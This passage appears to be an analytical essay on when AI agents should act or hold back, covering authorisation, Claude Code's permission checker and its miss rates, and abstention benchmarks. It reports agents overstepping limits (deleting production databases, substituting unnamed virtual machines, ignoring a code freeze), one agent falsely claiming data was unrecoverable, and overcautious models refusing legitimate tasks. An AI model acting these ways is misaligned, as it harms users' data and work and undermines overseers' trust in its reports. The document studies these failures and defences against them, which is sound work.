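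One answer is to let an agent raise its estimate of λ freely but lower it only with evidence it has checked. The assistant can treat the spreadsheet as valuable because the name looks important. Before treating it as replaceable, it has to check that the contents are identical to those of "budget copy" and that the other copy will stay where it is. For a generated file, it has to check that the script and its inputs still exist. A file name, a user's silence or a conclusion the agent reached earlier in the task would not be enough.

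This rule deliberately treats evidence unequally, and an agent with unbiased estimates would do better without it. The case for it depends partly on the pressure to finish and partly on how much more an agent can lose by underestimating λ than by overestimating it. If the true λ is 200, an agent that estimates 20 can lose up to 8.6 minutes per file compared with the best choice, while one that estimates 2,000 loses at most 0.9 minutes.

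The experiments with Alice's room partly support the rule. When Shah and colleagues made the robot overestimate how long Alice had been in the room, it still correctly inferred what it should avoid but became worse at inferring tasks she might want done. They also doubted whether a robot should act on a task it had inferred instead of the one it was given. The battery test shows why the rule shouldn't forbid lower estimates altogether. The robot kept the train running only because it had evidence that Alice was willing to use up a battery.

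The rule can make an agent too cautious, because the agent can always think of another reason why a file might matter. If each reason raises λ and only a completed check can lower it, the assistant may leave the whole folder untouched. An agent that suspects a file is valuable should therefore check it or move it to the trash before deciding to leave the job undone.

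## Whether the user authorised the action

An agent can correctly estimate all the harm an action would do and still be wrong to take it. If a user asks an agent to delete the user's own old files from a shared folder, deleting a colleague's worthless notes as well would do almost no harm, but neither the user nor the colleague agreed to it.

Authorisation has several parts, and a request can leave any of them unspecified. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes these parts from an access-control model by NIST, the US standards agency: who is acting, what they are doing, what they are doing it to, and in which environment. For example, "Clean up old branches" doesn't specify which branches are old, whether "clean up" means delete, or whether the user meant the shared server as well as their own machine.

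Agents tend to guess when a request is vague. The researchers took 69 routine maintenance tasks, wrote 32 versions of each request with different details left vague, and gave them to five combinations of coding agent and model with approval prompts switched off. In 56% to 68% of the runs where an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task needed. Vague targets caused most of the wrong-target errors. Indicating that a mistake would affect shared production systems barely reduced how often the agents acted, so they responded weakly to the stakes as well as to the limits of the request.

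### Permission as a cost or as a condition

An agent can treat a lack of permission as one more loss to weigh. It multiplies a penalty for overstepping by the probability that it lacks permission, adds the result to the expected loss from acting, and acts if the total is below the expected loss from holding back. Alternatively, permission can be a separate requirement. The agent then acts only if the user has authorised the action and acting has a lower expected loss than holding back, so even a very low expected loss can't make up for missing permission.

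Anthropic's log of incidents among its own staff includes a case where the two views can lead to different judgments. A user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the job it is considering cancelling is the user's. If it cancels and is wrong, a colleague loses 20 minutes of work. Leaving the user's job running wastes the equivalent of 10 minutes. Cancelling then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes and waiting has an expected loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes, so with no penalty for overstepping the agent should cancel. A penalty of v minutes raises the expected loss from cancelling to 2 + 0.1v, so the agent should wait if v is above 70. But if the user's job is wasting 100 minutes instead of 10, v would have to be above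 880. A large enough benefit outweighs any penalty a designer picks. On the condition view, the benefit doesn't matter until the agent has established whose job it is.

If the user can answer in half a minute, asking is best on both views. The views differ on what to do when nobody is there to ask.

Two good arguments support the condition view. First, calculating expected cost treats everyone's minutes as interchangeable, but the user can agree to risk only their own, and the colleague hasn't agreed to risk anything. Second, the cost view relies on the agent's estimates in exactly the cases where they are most likely to be wrong. The agent that deleted PocketOS's production data said it had guessed that only the test environment would be affected, and on the cost view that guess would have been a reason to go ahead.

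The request "Clean up old branches" is harder for the condition view to handle. A user who says this wants the agent to decide which branches are old, since otherwise they would have listed them. If nothing the agent selects is authorised, the request authorises nothing, and the agent has to come back with a list for approval every time. The same problem arises with the many small steps that no user mentions, such as creating a temporary file. A strict condition needs some exemption for harmless steps, and applying it requires judging how much harm a step could do.

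The user can largely avoid this problem by authorising a rule instead of a list. For example, "Delete branches on my own machine that I created and have already merged" leaves the agent to find the branches, but anyone can check whether a given branch qualifies.

### What Claude Code's checker reads

Anthropic's instructions for Claude Code's permission checker combine the two views. The checker doesn't review actions that only read information, or edits to files inside the project, because mistakes there do little harm. People can usually reverse the edits through version control. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project, goes to a separate model, which decides whether the user authorised it.

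For those actions, anything the agent chose for itself is "unauthorized until the user says otherwise". "Clean up my branches" therefore doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and the question "can we fix this?" isn't an instruction. The checker goes through more than twenty rules about what to block, then a short list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. It should block both the branch deletion and the job cancellation, because the agent picked the target in each case.

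The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic removed the explanations so the agent couldn't argue the checker into approving something. It removed the results because a web page or file can contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, putting both back made the checker worse at catching agents that went too far. The checker caught the most when Anthropic also removed the user's messages, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for.

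If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by its number, a checker that isn't shown the results can't determine where the number came from or who owns the job.

In automatic mode, a few actions stay blocked even when the user clearly permits them in the conversation. Anthropic added these "hard denies" in 2026, mainly to stop code or secrets being sent outside the organisation. To go ahead, the user has to run the command personally or leave automatic mode. Choosing the mode is also a form of permission, so it has to come from the right person. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), automatic mode is now the default on every plan, but settings stored in a project's own files can't turn it on.

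OpenAI puts more of its guidance into the agent itself by training its models to follow a company policy on high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that each developer can adjust.

### Fewer needless interruptions, more missed blocks

Claude Code's checker works in two stages. The first makes a fast yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the same information with step-by-step reasoning and can allow the action.

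Anthropic used 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents to measure how often actions were wrongly blocked, and its 52 real cases of agents going too far to measure how often actions that should have been blocked were not.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed blocks | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage therefore releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage flags, and about 11% of the unauthorised ones. The 17% miss rate is a rough figure because it is based on only 52 cases, of which about nine were missed. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

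For a permission checker, missing an action it should have blocked is much worse than blocking one wrongly, because after a wrongful block the agent receives the reason and usually finds another acceptable way to do the job. Yet at first sight, Anthropic seems to have made the same choice as the designers of spam filters, accepting many more misses to avoid a few wrongful blocks.

The tradeoff can still make sense, because harmless actions are far more common. Suppose one action in 1,000 is unauthorised. Over 10,000 actions, the second stage then prevents about 810 wrongful blocks and causes about one extra missed block, so it is worthwhile if a missed block is less than about 780 times as bad as a wrongful one. If a wrongful block means a ten-second retry, a missed block would have to lose less than about 130 minutes on average. If one action in 100 is unauthorised, that limit falls to about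 13 minutes. Anthropic doesn't report the true share of unauthorised actions, so outsiders can't tell whether the second stage is worthwhile, and the answer will differ between a hobby project and a company's production servers.

Wrongful blocks do little harm because the agent can retry, much as a spam filter's mistakes would matter less if it returned blocked mail to the sender. But this holds only while blocks are rare, because Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach twenty blocks after about 235 checked actions on average with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

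### Why the checker misses actions it recognises as dangerous

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified that the command would delete something or overwrite a project's shared history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tried to overwrite the shared history. Cleaning up the PR might involve that, but the user hadn't mentioned it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the checker treated that approval as standing permission.

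Consent is understandably harder to judge than danger. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous whoever runs it, but whether the user agreed to it depends on a few words they may have typed an hour earlier, with something else in mind. The second stage adds to the misses because it reviews only what the first stage has flagged. Each extra miss is an action that the fast filter stopped and the second stage wrongly allowed after longer reasoning. An agent makes much the same mistake when it reasons its way to a low estimate of the harm an action would do.

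Anthropic reports that it tried rewording the instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. Its later changes mostly help the checker judge danger. For example, the checker now receives a list of what has changed before a command that could discard unsaved work. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the checker with synthetic examples and Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Those examples were deliberately malicious, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17% for well-meaning agents that go too far.

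### An independent test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the checker on requests where consent was hard to judge. They wrote 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files, and placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. For example, a user might ask to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a colleague also had a job for that ticket. An answer key listed which targets the agent was allowed to change.

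The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were unauthorised. The checker let through 115 of the unauthorised changes (81%) and blocked the other 19%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised changes (20%), so on these tasks a block was almost no indication of whether the user had given permission.

The 81% and Anthropic's 17% answer different questions:

- Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. They had gone far enough over the line for a person to notice. The test actions often differed from permitted ones only in whose job or file they affected.
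- The 81% covers every change the agent made. Of the 115 misses, 51 were edits to project files, which the checker doesn't review. Among the changes it did review, it missed 64 of 91, or 70%.

Neither figure measures the chance that an agent's next action will do damage. More than half of the changes in the test were unauthorised because the researchers designed the requests to produce such errors. The share is presumably far smaller in ordinary work. By contrast, the commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers were clearly dangerous, and the checker caught 89% of them.

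The test also suggests that the checker lets the stakes affect its judgement of permission. When a request concerned production systems instead of a test area, the missed-block rate fell from 88% to 75%, but the wrongful-block rate rose from 9% to 35%. A checker that judged only authorisation would have treated both settings alike. This one blocked more often whether or not the user had authorised the action, as if high stakes were evidence that the user hadn't agreed.

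The checker made little difference overall. The agent completed 33% of tasks safely with it and 30% without it. An AI model labelled each action as authorised or not, and a human agreed with 44 of 50 labels, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the result.

### One sentence about scope

A checker can't enforce a limit that is missing from the information it receives. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues used the same 128 requests to measure how much of the problem came from missing information. They recorded the actions of three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and the decisions of each product's own checker. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, a request might be to delete stale files for a range of tickets, when only the answer key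 included the rule that the files had to belong to the user.

Ji and colleagues described their answer key as mechanically applying what each request said. Yang's count suggests that the key often went beyond the requests, so part of the 81% reflects limits that no reader could have known. The checker was still partly at fault, because it didn't apply its own default, which treats targets the agent chooses as unauthorised. Applying that default would have blocked most of these actions, along with many of the authorised ones.

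The researchers added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent was allowed to touch. They then had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Missed blocks before | Missed blocks after | Wrongful blocks before | Wrongful blocks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

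Both types of error fell in all three products because the checkers had better information, whereas moving a threshold would have reduced one and increased the other. Only the drop in Codex's wrongful blocks was small enough that chance could plausibly explain it (p = 0.057).

A stronger model didn't help in the same way. With the original requests, switching to a more capable model from the same company raised Codex's misses from 77 to 82 out of 84 and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer every time it reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, Claude Code's wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134 after the switch.

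Yang's team also put ten model settings through a common checking procedure and found that more information about the targets helped only when the checker knew the rule. With the original requests, adding the results of the agent's earlier tool calls left the average miss rate at about 60%. With the scope sentence included, adding those results cut the rate from 9% to 2%. The effect was largest for jobs cancelled by number, where misses fell from 60% to 4%. The checker needs to know both who owns a job and that ownership matters. Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results protects against hostile text, but it leaves the checker unable to find out who owns the job.

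Codex's remaining errors test the cost view in practice. Its checker rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is, then combines the two ratings. In one run with the scope sentence, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. For 15 of those 16, its reasons mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small, so low potential harm outweighed the lack of permission. The two views disagree about whether that was a mistake, but a user who had just written down the limits would probably be annoyed.

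The sentence helped the agents even more than the checkers. When Yang's team reran all the tasks with it, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks ending in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for other reasons.

These are best-case results, because the sentences came from the answer key and were complete and correct. Real users will forget things, and nobody has tested what happens when the stated scope is only partly correct. Still, writing one sentence takes far less effort than approving dozens of commands. For the shared folder, the user could write, "Only delete files that I created, and only in Drafts." That would protect the colleague's notes, though the assistant would still have to work out whether anyone needs the user's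 own spreadsheet.

### When an agent reads silence as permission

Claude Code's checker is supposed to treat an action as refused if the user hasn't said whether it is allowed. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026, tended to do the opposite. The system card attributes much of the model's misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness and to "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited".

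In one case inside the company, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. Because the user had named the exact machines, a checker that compared each of the agent's targets with the request should have stopped the substitution, however plausible the agent's reasons were.

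OpenAI used simulation to estimate how often the model does such things. It took the beginnings of real coding sessions by its employees, had the model continue them with simulated tools, and graded the final turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The model reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the longest bar in OpenAI's chart at 0.00251, or about 1 in 400.

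OpenAI graded only one turn of each session, so the 1 in 400 figure is a rate per turn, not a share of coding tasks as Transformer describes it. If every turn carried the same independent risk, a session of 100 turns would have a 22% chance of at least one such action. Real risks cluster, so the true figure is probably lower. Level 3 also includes disabling monitoring and uploading sensitive data, so the 1 in 400 isn't a rate of deletions. OpenAI suspects the model's greater persistence at high reasoning effort is part of the cause, and found the problem more pronounced when instructions stressed persistence.

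The deletions that users reported that month seem to have been a different kind of mistake. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged "a handful" of cases, without saying how many sessions they came from. The model was running with full access and without a sandbox, which would have limited what it could reach. While setting up a temporary directory, it wiped the user's home directory instead. Nobody had authorised that, but on OpenAI's account the deletion was accidental. A rule against touching personal files might not have helped, because the model would not have recognised that it was breaking the rule. A sandbox could have contained the damage.

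Later models appear to be better. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still drew some flags, though they cover more than destructive actions.

### A freeze that the agent ignored

When a user has explicitly prohibited an action, it should be easy for an agent to tell that the action is unauthorised. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent on the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted his production database anyway, then falsely told him that he couldn't restore the data.

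Yang's 384 runs had no failures, which suggests that such behaviour is rare when the limits are clear. But even if the runs were fully independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%. The tasks were also short and the opening request stated the limits, whereas Lemkin had been working with his agent for days.

Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones. This kind of separation limits what an agent can do even if it ignores or misreads an instruction, provided its credentials don't give it access to production. PocketOS had a separate test environment too, but the token its agent found could delete production data.

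## When holding back is the costlier error

Most of the safeguards described so far make an agent act less often. They prevent some disasters, but they also leave work undone. Somebody who thinks agents are already too timid could argue as follows:

1. People notice wrongful actions more than missed ones, so they exaggerate the harm that wrongful actions do.
2. Missed actions are far more common, so their small costs add up to more.
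3. Backups, version control and trash folders make most mistakes cheap to undo.
4. Holding back can do permanent harm too.

Designers should therefore stop giving wrongful actions so much more weight.

Many wrongful actions go unnoticed, as an unsent reply does. A deleted database makes the news, but an overwritten budget looks normal, and a team may not miss a deleted spreadsheet for a year. If wrongly acting and wrongly holding back both do hidden harm, designers should measure the harm from each instead of assuming that they are equally bad.

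The threshold formula already accounts for how common each error is, because it compares expected losses in every decision. The complaint about frequency is fair only against an agent that applies one strict threshold to everything. Suppose an agent has 1,000 build caches, each 97% likely to be unneeded. Deleting a needed cache wastes 5 minutes, and keeping an unneeded one wastes 1 minute. On average, keeping them all wastes 970 minutes and deleting them all wastes 150. An agent that keeps them all because it applies the 99.99% confidence threshold meant for manuscripts wastes over 13 hours more than one that deletes them.

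Some mistakes are also easier to undo than others. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, many users never recovered all their data. Where good backups exist, the cost ratio should already be lower to reflect them.

The most serious of these objections is that holding back can cause permanent harm. Much of the advice about irreversible actions assumes that waiting keeps options open, which isn't always true.

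### A leaked key at 11 p.m.

When a database's disk fills up, the database may stop accepting new records, and the company loses the orders that customers would have placed. A quotation left in the drafts folder past the client's deadline is worthless. Data-protection law can require a company to erase a customer's records by a certain date, and moving them to the trash may not be enough, because the company still holds them.

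Suppose a company has authorised an agent to find and disable leaked credentials. At 11 p.m. the agent finds a working access key in a code repository, but can't tell whether outsiders can see the repository. Nobody will be available until 7 a.m. Disabling the key stops a nightly report, which takes somebody 30 minutes to rerun. If outsiders can see the key, there is a 20% chance that an attacker uses it before morning. Cleaning up would take 3,000 minutes, so the average loss from leaving the key active in that case is 600 minutes.

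| | Outsiders can see the key | Only staff can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Disable it now | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Leave it until morning | 600 minutes | 0 |

Elkan's general formula gives

t = (30 − 0) / [(30 − 0) + (600 − 30)] = 30/600 = 5%

A missed action is 19 times as bad as a wrongful one (570/30), so the agent should disable the key if there is more than a 5% chance that outsiders can see it.

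This result depends on the details. If the chance of an attack were 2% instead of 20%, the threshold would be 50%. It would also be 50% if the agent could only delete the key permanently and replacing it took 300 minutes, so a recoverable action is valuable even in an emergency. If disabling the key shut down the company's payments overnight, a loss equivalent to 2,000 minutes, the agent should wake somebody up and leave the key alone, however likely the leak was.

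An agent can also wrongly convince itself that a situation is urgent. The one that deleted PocketOS's data was also trying to fix a credential problem, but waiting would have done no harm. An agent needs evidence of a real deadline before it assumes a low cost ratio, just as it needs evidence of another copy before it assumes a file has little value.

A series of short delays can do more harm than acting, even when each delay seems like the better choice. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a simulated robot with two almost equally good first moves. Each time it replans, waiting another moment seems slightly better than committing to either move, so it never sets off. The agent with the key could make the same mistake. If there is a 10% chance that outsiders can see the key, leaving it active loses an average of 7.5 minutes per hour, while disabling it loses 30 minutes. An agent that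 considers one hour at a time will therefore wait all night and lose an average of 60 minutes. It should compare disabling the key now with leaving it active until somebody can take over.

### The filter that blocks nothing

As λ grows, the threshold λ/(1 + λ) approaches 100%. If the penalty for wrongful actions were unlimited, an agent with any doubt could never act.

A spam filter can easily avoid losing real mail by delivering everything. Androutsopoulos and colleagues calculated a *weighted accuracy* that counts each legitimate message as λ messages. On their collection, having no filter scores 83.4% when λ is 1 and 99.98% when λ is 999. The simplest real filter caught most of the spam but scored 99.91% at λ = 999, which is worse than having no filter. Raising λ further moves the no-filter score closer to 100%, although the user still has to delete all 481 spam messages by hand.

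Treating a loss as infinitely bad may not even help an agent prevent it. Suppose an agent assigns an infinite penalty to losing the only copy of a manuscript. The disk holding the manuscript has a one in ten chance of failing tonight, and copying it to another disk has a one in a million chance of corrupting it. The manuscript could be lost whether the agent copies it or leaves it where it is, so both choices have an infinite expected penalty, and the agent can't tell that copying is far safer. With any finite penalty, copying would have the lower expected penalty.

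The penalty also has to be set for each case. Losing the 300-hour manuscript was 18,000 times as bad as keeping it only because keeping it meant a minute of clutter. If keeping it would destroy 100 hours of somebody else's work, losing it is only three times as bad.

Under a fixed ban on an action, unlike an unlimited penalty, the agent can still compare its other options by their ordinary losses. But a ban also causes losses. A company that forbids agents to touch credentials loses an average of 600 minutes each time an outsider can see a key overnight, unless it gives the agent somebody to call.

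*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) argues that trying to remove every risk from a trivial task is irrational, because an agent's thinking and checking also use resources. It proposes measuring an agent's effort against the minimum the task requires. An assistant that spends ten minutes investigating a file to avoid one minute of cleanup has wasted nine minutes, even if its decision is right.

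### Whose time counts

Returning suspected spam to its sender looks cheaper if nobody counts the sender's effort in resending real mail. The results that Androutsopoulos and colleagues reported for the simplest version of their filter, with the best number of words for each threshold, give the following approximate costs, counted in missed spams:

| Threshold for blocking | Real mail returned | Spam missed | Cost if the sender's work is ignored (λ = 1) | Cost if it counts (λ = 9) |
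|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 | 91 | 104 | 208 |
| 90% | 2 | 111 | 113 | 129 |

A recipient who ignores the senders' work would choose the 50% threshold and avoid the equivalent of 9 missed spams. If we include the senders' work, that choice increases the total harm by the equivalent of 79 missed spams.

An agent that handles shared files can shift losses onto other people in the same way. If the old spreadsheet belongs to a colleague and the user never opens it, the user loses nothing when the agent deletes it. An agent that counts only the user's time would set λ at 0 and delete the file on the slightest suspicion that it was clutter. The agent should count the colleague's 200 minutes too, but counting them doesn't give it permission to risk them.

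Caution can be unfair when it takes up other people's time. Suppose an assistant, before deleting a spreadsheet, emails all 40 members of a team to ask whether anybody needs it. The user spends no time on this, but if each colleague takes a minute to read the message, the team loses 40 minutes to avoid clutter that would have wasted one. An agent that writes to customers or suppliers should also count the time they spend answering its questions.

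People outside the conversation can also suffer when an agent holds back, such as a supplier waiting for a payment that the agent has paused. In the leaked-key example, the 3,000 minutes cover only the company's clean-up, so if an attacker could copy customers' addresses, leaving the key active would do more harm than that figure reflects. The agent should count the losses of everyone it includes from the same starting point for both choices, as Elkan advised.

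### Experiments with quitting and abstaining

A test that gives credit only for holding back will favour an agent that never acts. To study what happens when agents can quit, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave 12 models 144 simulated high-stakes tasks in which a harmless request left out something important. In one, the user asked an agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note listed two addresses.

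One version of the instructions mentioned that the agent could quit. A stricter version required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to proceed safely. A language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. The table compares the ordinary instructions with the strict version.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit under strict instructions |
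|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 0.78 → 1.18 | 1.00 → 0.97 | |

Bonagiri and colleagues found that safety rose by 0.40 on average while helpfulness fell by only 0.03, a tradeoff they consider highly favourable. Just mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17.

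However, the agents' average helpfulness score was only 1 before quitting was mentioned, so it couldn't fall much further. A score of 1 means there was only a small chance that the agent had done what the user wanted. Every request was also missing information, and the simulator was designed to make failure more likely. The study had no matching tasks where the agent knew enough to go ahead, so it can't show how often the strict instructions would make agents quit tasks they should have continued.

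Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested agents for both errors. They first gave coding agents 200 reports of already-fixed bugs. The five models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling agents to reproduce the bug first, then fix it or abstain, raised the share of correct abstentions from 65% to 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 61% to 89% for GPT-5.4 mini. Telling them to reproduce the bug didn't help when the instruction left out the option to abstain.

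The researchers then tested the models on 150 cases in which an earlier attempt had failed to fix the bug properly. Abstaining was a mistake in these cases, and the same instruction made it more common. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly abstained 81% of the time with the instruction, up from 71% without it, and GPT-5.4 mini 94%, up from 77%. The instruction did no clear harm on bugs that nobody had tried to fix. It seems to have failed when the code looked finished but wasn't, which is when a careful check is most useful.

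The broadest comparison is *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, such as a missing name or a broken tool. The agent should complete one task in each pair and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. The 17 models tested passed an average of 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should abstain. The best model got both tasks right in only 59.5% of pairs.

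When a task calls for action, an agent can fail by abstaining or by trying and missing a step. Liu and colleagues reported wrongful abstentions separately for three models, with the usual instructions and with a strict warning to refuse or ask if anything was unclear or contradictory.

| Model | Abstained when it should act | Abstained when it should abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.4% → 11.5% | 44.0% → 75.1% |
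| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.6% → 9.5% | 43.0% → 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8% → 40.7% | 79.0% → 92.9% |

The warning greatly improved the two bolder models but made Claude Opus 4.7 refuse two in five of the tasks it should have done. Its share of fully correct pairs fell from 59% to 51%.

Half the tasks in this test call for abstention, which is probably far more than in ordinary work. If the share were 1 in 20, the warning would make Claude Opus 4.7 abstain correctly about 7 more times and wrongly about 208 more times over 1,000 tasks. The warning would then be worthwhile only if failing to abstain were at least 30 times as bad as abstaining wrongly. For Gemini 3 Flash, the break-even ratio is about 4. Some failures to abstain were harmless because the agent stopped without explaining why, so the break-even ratio could be higher if only wrongful actions were counted.

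Liu and colleagues also separated a model's ability to tell the two kinds of task apart from its general readiness to abstain. They measured that ability as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of should-abstain tasks on which the model abstains, F is the share of should-act tasks on which it abstains, and z converts each share to a position on a normal curve. A model that can't tell the tasks apart scores 0. The strict warning barely changed Claude Opus 4.7's score, from 1.73 to 1.77, so it made the model more cautious without making it more discerning. The other two models' scores rose by more than 0.4, but the researchers had written the warning with the test's categories in mind.

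The models' refusals also barely depended on the stakes. On tasks where they should have held back, they refused 63% of those that would change something and 62% of those that only asked for information. An agent that sensibly weighed the harm of acting wrongly against the harm of refusing wrongly would be more careful with tasks that change something.

### Should designers build agents to abstain?

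*Designing for Doubt* argues that agents' training and testing push them towards acting. Human raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task. Many benchmarks give an agent full credit for a lucky guess and none for asking a sensible question. Product teams see at once when an agent's questions annoy users, while the harm from an unauthorised action may appear later and be hard to trace.

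The paper proposes that an agent should pause when it lacks a required detail, can't confirm something its next step depends on, or doesn't have permission for a consequential action. It should then ask for the missing detail, make one limited check, or hand over to a person. Software outside the model enforces these pauses by inspecting each tool call before it runs.

One reply is that some incentives favour inaction. The paper cites a finding that an agent returning empty responses scored 38% on a well-known benchmark, more than GPT-4o. In the paper's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 29% of tasks that the user had explicitly authorised, even though it was told to proceed efficiently and not delay.

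Holding back can also cause delayed harm. If a client quietly goes elsewhere because a quotation never arrived, the company may never connect the loss to the agent's caution. Counting users' complaints about interruptions doesn't capture that loss either.

In the same tests, adding cautious instructions to GPT-4o's prompt raised the share of hazardous actions it blocked from 53% to 83%, but cut the share of authorised tasks it completed from 79% to 4%. This is a good argument against relying on warnings, but not against the proposal itself, because with the external checks GPT-4o blocked 90% of hazardous actions and completed 92% of authorised tasks. The checks did better than the cautious prompt on hazardous actions for all seven models, and on authorised tasks for six of them.

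However, the evidence that the checks leave useful work alone is weak. The test had 120 hazardous scenarios but only 24 authorised ones, so GPT-4o's 92% means 22 out of 24, and its true rate could plausibly be between 73% and 99%. The scores also don't measure how long a pause lasts or how much harm it does. Asking a person to decide works well at 2 p.m. but may be useless at 11 p.m., and people who get too many requests approve them without looking.

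The proposal is therefore most convincing when an action could do great harm and somebody can answer in time. It allows different rules for different tools, and those rules should also state what the agent may do if nobody answers.

### Which error deserves more weight

Mistaken actions deserve more weight than mistaken inaction when nobody can restore what the agent changes, the loss would fall on people who haven't agreed to the risk, and the agent can wait and still act later. Most permanent deletions meet these conditions, as do many messages to people outside the organisation.

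An agent should give more weight to the risk of not acting when a real deadline will pass before anyone can answer its question, missing that deadline would do lasting harm, and someone could easily undo the action if it proved wrong. The user must also have authorised the action, preferably by deciding in advance what the agent should do in an emergency. Disabling the leaked key meets all of these conditions.

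If wrongly acting and wrongly holding back would both do permanent harm, time to ask is especially valuable. For example, a customer may have a legal right to have their records erased within a month, while a court has ordered the company to keep them as evidence. The agent should tell the company's lawyers as soon as the request arrives, while they still have weeks to decide, rather than settle the conflict itself by estimating how much worse one error would be than the other.
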